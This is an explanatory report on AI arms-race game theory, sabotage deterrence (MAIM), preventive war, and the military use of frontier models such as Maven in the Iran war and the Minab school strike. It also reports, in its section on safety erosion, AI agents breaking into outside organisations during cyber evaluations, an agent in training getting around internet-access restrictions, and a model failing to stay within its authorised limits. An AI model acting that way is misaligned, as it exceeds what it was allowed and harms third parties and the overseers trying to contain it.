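The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction is often about 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about that bad. The paper's model depends on how much more dangerous AI becomes when a state races to build it, which those surveys did not measure.

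Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Readers can check the algebra, so the affiliation matters more for the choice of assumptions and for the claim that states increasingly fear losing control. As evidence for that claim, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, which dropped part of Biden's policy. Public alarm may have grown since, but it affects the game only if it alters what governments want.

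### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

People who defend racing often say they would like to stop but cannot, because others will build the technology if they don't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, describes and disputes this argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute who makes the related point that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Their model largely supports him about pausing alone, given how high the second threshold can be, but not about a pause that both sides keep.

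*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows when the popular argument is right. In it, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and developing it faster but less safely. If either accelerates, both face the added danger. A country with a cautious rival should accelerate if it gains more from the improved chance of coming first than it loses from the added danger.

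Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. A country that accelerates alone comes first three times in four, and otherwise the odds are even. If both countries lose 1 whenever either accelerates, the expected payoffs are 7 for accelerating alone, 6 each for mutual caution, 5 each for mutual acceleration and 3 for being cautious alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would get more from mutual caution. If the shared loss is 3 instead, accelerating against a cautious rival yields only 5, compared with 6 for mutual caution. It is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and each country will be cautious if it trusts the other to be.

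Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence falls into this second category, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, a rival might go to war to stop the project, the developer could lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, and whoever did control it could overpower the developer's own country. A state that expects such an advantage should therefore take these dangers just as seriously and prefer that nobody race.

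They illustrate the choice with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This is why they think checks on an agreement need not be perfect.

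That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need at least even odds that its rival would hold back to justify doing the same. Katzke and Futerman defend the low number because of the dangers a winner would face, but a government confident in its engineers and its secrecy would choose a higher one. A ruler who expected to control the system personally and did not see concentrated power as a danger might also choose a higher number.

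They also give an example in which a state races despite a serious fear of extinction. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5%.

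The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both treat a mutual race as stable, and in both a state's choice depends on how the dangers of racing compare with the prize. A government that thinks loss of control is very unlikely may be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that thinks it likely may be in a trust dilemma. A state in a trust dilemma should still race if it expects its rival to, so one government that sees little danger can be enough to start a race.

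The case for pausing alone depends on whether one state's caution makes anybody safer. Abraham and colleagues assume that it does not. In their model, the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a state should always race if its rival does. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a cautious state makes the world safer whenever it wins. Roussel and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth if the leader is far enough ahead to win while being careful.

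In another version of the RAND model, countries choose repeatedly and earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. If careful development earns higher returns in the meantime, cooperation can last even when the prize outweighs the risk. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because the interim returns then count for less. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives more reason for hope, suggesting that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

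A government that cannot tell which game it is in has another option. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than stake everything on winning or try to slow progress. These measures would be useful whichever game the country is in, although they would do less about loss of control than about a hostile state.

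### Does competition erode safety in practice?

All these models assume that competitors gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The Manhattan Project gives mixed support for this. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay so scientists could do more calculations. Their calculations showed this was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues remained worried until after the first test. Uncertainty about Germany's progress helped keep the project moving. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

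Among AI companies, the clearest sign of erosion is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped that pledge and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

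In terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, Anthropic had decided that pausing while others continued was worthwhile only from a strong position. Anthropic weakened a commitment because of competition, as critics of racing predict. The change does not by itself show that Anthropic's models became less safe, since a company can drop a promise and still take the precautions it had promised.

That summer, leading companies did stop some of their work. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier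 training environments for several weeks. It announced this in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company paused other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that let them operate tools. Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

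These pauses are good evidence against the claim that a leading company can never risk stopping. OpenAI gave up a planned product while its competitors were still selling theirs. But the pauses were short or covered only part of the work, and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by late November. The pauses also followed incidents that could bring the companies blame, lawsuits and lost customers. In models of the race, the whole world shares the harm from a disaster, so a developer has too little reason to prevent it. A company whose own agents have just broken into somebody's computers bears more of the harm itself, so it has a stronger reason to stop.

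Governments have not faced a comparable test. American companies could pause for a few weeks without the United States having to accept the risk that China might overtake it. A president would find it much harder to support a pause long enough to create that risk.

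## Would a rival sabotage or attack the leading programme?

A state that is losing the race can also try to stop the leader. It might corrupt a training run, cut the power to a data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it. Spying and covert sabotage are likely if governments come to see a rival's AI as a threat to their survival, since they already do both to each other when less is at stake. An open attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres is much less likely, but it becomes easier to imagine if one side can see that the other's AI is rapidly improving itself.

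### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that deters nuclear attack.

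One argument is that rivals who expect superintelligence to give its developer a decisive strategic advantage will act against the project before it is finished. They would have a reason to do so even if they trusted the developer, because an AI that escaped the developer's control would threaten them too.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Its proponents argue that the world is already close to it, because a capable state could disrupt any frontier project today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, weak security at most laboratories and fragile chip supply chains. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents expect it to become "the default regime" as governments recognise the danger. But David Abecassis,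 in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Some sabotage may have stayed secret, but an attack can't deter anyone if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault.

The proposed response is a ladder, which gives the rival a chance to back down at each step:

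1. spying on the rival's progress
2. covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centres and their power supply
5. wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

A longer list from IAPS includes assassinating leading researchers. The top item is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy electronics across much of the country.

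To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke them and how they would escalate in response. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and to avoid fortifying them in ways that suggest they are preparing to seek dominance. They propose that inspections eventually supplement spying.

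### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's cities | To delay or disable an AI project, with wider attacks if that fails |
| What its rival can see | Missile launches | Data centres and chip purchases, but not reliably what the models can do |
| How fast it must act | Within minutes of a launch | Within days or years of AI starting to improve itself, depending on the forecast |
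| Whether retaliation survives a first blow | Very probably | Unclear, but the threatening state means to strike first |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and conclude that it lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. They add that a victim knows who launched a missile but may not know who sabotaged its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so the threatening state doesn't need forces that can survive an attack or certainty about who carried one out. They argue that the prospect of sabotage may deter a developer regardless of who is responsible.

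The threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is hard to carry out because the state that wants to preserve the balance has to attack first, whereas nuclear powers preserve it by not attacking. It would also be attacking in peacetime, against work that most of the world considers legitimate, so its leaders would need to be very sure they had judged the rival's programme correctly.

### Can rivals tell how close a project is?

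Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can also produce a sudden advance. DeepSeek's R1, which needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models, surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations.

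Misjudging a rival's progress could be disastrous, whether a government overestimates it or underestimates it. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage what they took for a superintelligence project. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. Each side would also know that the other faced this uncertainty, and a state that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. Spying may not ease the tension, since an agent who monitors a project can also steal from it.

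Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, which would reduce the uncertainty. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a credible threat to obtain the inspections. The state could threaten other targets until its rival accepted inspections, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

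Uncertainty would trouble rivals even without MAIM, but it matters more if leaders plan to attack based on their estimates. Those estimates would be rough. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

### Where would the line be?

AI improves in small steps, so a developer could approach superintelligence without any single step seeming to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own, such as a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation. They say most projections put the time from that point to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond.

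MIRI objects that recursion might move too fast for this, and that waiting for it leaves almost no margin for error. Ordinary commercial work also produces the abilities that recursion requires, since a model that programs better is usually more useful for AI research. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these activities more easily, but such a line would delay many of AI's benefits. It would also forbid much of what both countries are now building, so neither is likely to accept it soon.

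Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. IAPS gives the example of Russian commanders, who do not know exactly which incursion by their aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot. These cases show that vague threats can work, but they involve events that both sides can recognise, such as a blackout or an aircraft in foreign airspace. A government might not even know that one of its own companies had begun recursion.

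### Does sabotage do more than delay?

Developers watch training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Destroying the hardware is harder still when different organisations run it in many places. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, and both projects continued, but more slowly. MIRI admits this is a small sample, and war games show more about players' expectations than about how real attacks would go.

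Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A state that gives in to the threat of attack loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if the attack succeeded. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of ending the programme. Carrying on leaves the state a 40% chance of finishing, which it would give up by stopping. If the programme is all that is at stake, the threat gives the state no reason to stop.

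Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it carried on despite minor sabotage and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures.

This is a good answer for a government that mainly wants time to catch up, but it doesn't show that the threat would prevent the attempt. MIRI argues that to prevent it, a state would probably have to threaten punishment, meaning harm beyond the AI project. Deterrence scholars generally consider such threats less stable than a credible ability to make the project fail.

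### Could the threat start the war it is meant to prevent?

The target of sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. American leaders could follow the same reasoning and dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, perhaps wrongly.

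Hendrycks and Khoja quote and dispute Rehman and colleagues' description of the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect other governments to come round to this view, just as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think that an escalation ladder known in advance is safer than improvised attacks. But they concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

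The escalation ladder would help most if both sides understood it the same way. In a security dilemma they may not, because the developer sees its AI as a research tool while the saboteur sees it as preparation for conquest. Each time a step fails, the saboteur must also choose between accepting defeat and doing something more dangerous.

In his IAPS review of the debate, Oscar Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and he notes that the steps are not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States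 to escalate.

### Would a state go to war to stop a rival's AI?

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. States have fought such wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But leaders who had never seen superintelligence might dismiss it as science fiction, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. In a 2025 RAND working paper that Rendall and colleagues cite, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what makes such wars more or less likely, and they rate the danger far lower than Hendrycks and his co-authors do.

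A simple calculation shows why leaders would hesitate to strike, and what could change their minds. Suppose a government thinks a major war would be as bad as domination by its rival. It estimates a 30% chance that the rival's project will lead to domination, and a 50% chance that a strike would prevent this. The strike would then reduce the risk of domination by 15 percentage points, so it makes sense only if the chance that it starts a major war is below 15%. Few leaders could be that confident that bombing a nuclear power wouldn't start a major war.

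If the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, the government might raise its estimate of the risk of domination from 30% to 90%. A strike would then make sense at any risk of war below 45%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be especially likely during an evident intelligence explosion. They compare the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war. But a fast explosion might leave too little time to plan an attack, and one that the rival kept secret would not provoke an attack.

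Beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as AI itself. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from the RAND research, in *Import AI 430*, that advisers who convince governments that AI will transform the balance of power may make war more likely, but that if they keep quiet, they leave those governments unprepared.

### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including those that American AI companies rely on. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. China could slow American AI by blockading Taiwan or damaging its chip factories, without attacking American soil. Export controls already keep many of the best chips from Chinese companies, so China would probably lose less from the disruption than the United States would.

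This would be a poor way to stop a project that was nearly complete, because chips already installed in American data centres would keep working. It would also risk the war with the United States that covert sabotage is supposed to avoid. AI is therefore more likely to worsen a crisis over Taiwan than to cause one. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that such a crisis leads to war. IAPS observes that attacks on data centres in the United States would also seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

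### Proposals for a declared policy

No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM. The United States restricts chip exports and has agreed with China on a way for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but neither measure involves a threat to sabotage a foreign project. MAIM's proponents want Washington to state clearly how it would treat a rival's destabilising AI project.

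The main proposal of 2026, a national AI deterrence strategy, is close to the reverse. It would commit the government to clear policies for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked this strategy as the most important priority for AI security. Their ranking suggests that they did not think the United States had an adequate policy. The strategy was not among their ten most cost-effective measures, a list that also took account of how hard each measure would be and how much others were already doing.

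Two of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM have since proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller propose "AGI Rideout", a strategy of resilience meant to discourage attack and modelled on developments that stabilised the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

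These proposals require opposite decisions about security. According to IAPS, a government that favours MAIM might leave its AI projects below the highest level of protection, so that rivals could monitor them and, if necessary, disable them without missiles. A government that wants to keep its lead would fortify its data centres and promise severe retaliation for sabotage. If it also threatened to sabotage everyone else's projects, its rivals would have good reason to think it was seeking dominance.

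## How do armed forces use frontier models?

Armed forces use frontier models mostly to handle information. The models summarise reports, search intelligence, rank possible targets and draft plans. The best-documented programme is American. Press reports say the United States used Anthropic's Claude to help with targeting in its 2026 war with Iran. American commanders say people still decide what to strike, but someone who approves hundreds of strikes a day may check each one less carefully.

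### One strike through Maven

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system in detail, though it relies partly on Palantir's own documents.

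Suppose an American command is looking for a truck that carries missiles. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications supply the raw data. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources. Analysts could not review all this themselves. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Errors can arise even at this stage, because the truck may be under a net or the last clear picture of the area may be years old.

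Computer vision, an older kind of AI that engineers train to recognise particular objects, then scans the images and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. A frontier model adds little at this step. The vision software makes many mistakes. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. The article also cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since.

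Next, Maven puts the suspected launcher on a map with radar tracks, intercepts, friendly units and entries from intelligence databases. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Combining the data saves most of that labour, but it can also spread an old mistake, such as a building wrongly listed as a barracks, to everyone who opens the map.

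A frontier model is most useful once the data are in one place. An officer can ask in ordinary English which launchers moved overnight and get a summary. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, says language models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help to interpret an enemy's intent and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. But a language model can invent a detail, or leave out the one report that contradicts the others. An omission is often harder to spot than a computer-vision error, such as a box drawn around the wrong truck, because the officer has to read the original reports to find it.

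Maven also compares available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. Ordinary software can make this comparison, and a language model can explain the options. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. According to Military Times, Claude also drafted legal justifications for strikes in Iran. A lawyer who starts from such a draft checks the target less independently, because the same system helped propose the target.

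The officer orders the strike on the same screen. This used to take eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. A cruise missile flies to the coordinates it receives, so it hits a wrongly chosen building as accurately as the right one. Drones and satellites then film the damage. Computer vision can detect a collapsed roof and a language model can draft the damage report, but neither can identify from the images who was inside. The report may therefore record the strike as a success if the database still lists the building as a barracks.

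In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. Its evidence on speed is good, but it gives no error rates to support the claim about rigour.

### What the Pentagon has bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI contracts, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that include warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. The contracts also mention refining frontier models for cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

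Besides supplying software, the companies promised to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and plans. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. Independent testers would not have that conflict, but they would need access to the models and to classified information about how the armed forces use them.

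An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. It has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. Two other documents asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such term. OpenAI says its signed agreement bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot check how anyone enforces this. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

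The companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models, according to DW. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some had active contracts, while others had only agreements with contracts to follow. One agreement calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to an anonymous source in The Commercial Dispatch.

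Maven depended on Claude for its language-model features because Anthropic was the first frontier developer on classified networks. The Pentagon replaced Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had switched months earlier and that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

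Most people in the US defence department encounter frontier models through GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for unclassified work by more than 3 million staff and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the site began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. People use it for planning documents, travel forms and similar paperwork. An office with access to a frontier model may not get its full benefit. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours of work on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to email.

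The Pentagon seems to expect to depend on Maven for years. In March 2026 it decided to make the system a permanent acquisition programme, and its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. The office supports Maven, and The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue unchanged.

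### Venezuela and Iran

The evidence of wartime use is much stronger for Maven than for any particular language model. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. CSIS adds that they reportedly accessed it through a Palantir system. It is unclear from these accounts what Claude did, which could have been anything from translating documents to helping plan the raid.

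More sources describe the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of data while people decided what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). He spoke on the record, but in general terms.

The more specific claims come from unnamed people. The News International carried a Washington Post report in which three of them said that Maven, with Claude built in, was providing targeting and target priorities in real time. The New York Times (2026) reported more cautiously that Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may describe the same work, since an analyst could turn a point of interest into a target, but the difference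 matters when judging who or what made a mistake.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These totals do not show how much AI contributed, because planners can choose targets long before a war and the number of aircraft and missiles also limits the pace of strikes.

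### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated it from the base for years.

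The Pentagon has not published its investigation into the strike on an Iranian school. In October 2026 it planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, though the inquiry was officially still open. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the inquiry. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts to staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

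The central error was in a database that still listed the site as a military facility, although commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. This mistake did not require AI, as former military officials told Semafor in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

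The investigators criticised how people used AI. Some staff at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-check old intelligence, but that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

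No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own or mistook it for a barracks in an image, or that Claude handled that target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part. The evidence connects AI to the strike indirectly, through misplaced trust in Maven and possibly through the pace of targeting that Maven allowed. That evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame onto a machine or a contractor.

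People remain legally responsible whichever account is right. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that even an honest mistake can violate the laws of war if the attacker did not take all feasible precautions.

### China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence about its use of AI comes from purchases, patents and research papers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University, analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. The PLA, like the Pentagon,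 is therefore buying from companies outside its traditional defence industry.

In an October 2025 investigation, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier that year, a senior American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records, a count Reuters could not verify. Neither figure measures how many units use the model in operations, since a tender describes what a unit wants to buy. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor can build on the model without the company's help.

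The projects range from hospital software to weapons. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system based on DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. Their claim does not cover the quality of the assessments.

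The PLA can use American open-weight models in the same way. In 2024 researchers linked to its Academy of Military Science described a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta said its licence forbade military use, but it had no practical way to stop them. The records are good evidence that the PLA wants language models for planning and intelligence, but they contain little reliable evidence of how well the models work. China may also have a system as capable as Maven that it has never described publicly.

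### Israel, Ukraine and Russia

Israel's war in Gaza produced the most detailed allegations about machine-assisted targeting. In April 2024 six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. As the officers described it, Lavender used machine learning to score people and was not a frontier model.

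Israel has also bought AI services from Microsoft, including OpenAI's models, and uses AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations. An Israeli officer told the Associated Press in 2025 that machine translation had confused an Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for a payment. The officer did not say which company's software made the error. A mistake like this could make a conversation about money look like evidence of an attack, and an analyst who can't read Arabic would not notice.

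In Ukraine, both sides use AI mainly to help drones reach their targets when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. The software is a small vision model that runs on the drone, since a frontier model needs far more computing power than a small drone can carry. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Russia may give its drones more autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence, which is not a neutral source, says that Russia's V2U drone carries an Nvidia computer and can find and select targets by itself.

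### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system gives a person information or advice, and the person decides whether to use force. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Maven is decision support when it proposes a building as a target and an officer approves the strike. A drone sent to search an area and attack any tank it finds is an autonomous weapon, even if its software is much simpler than a frontier model.

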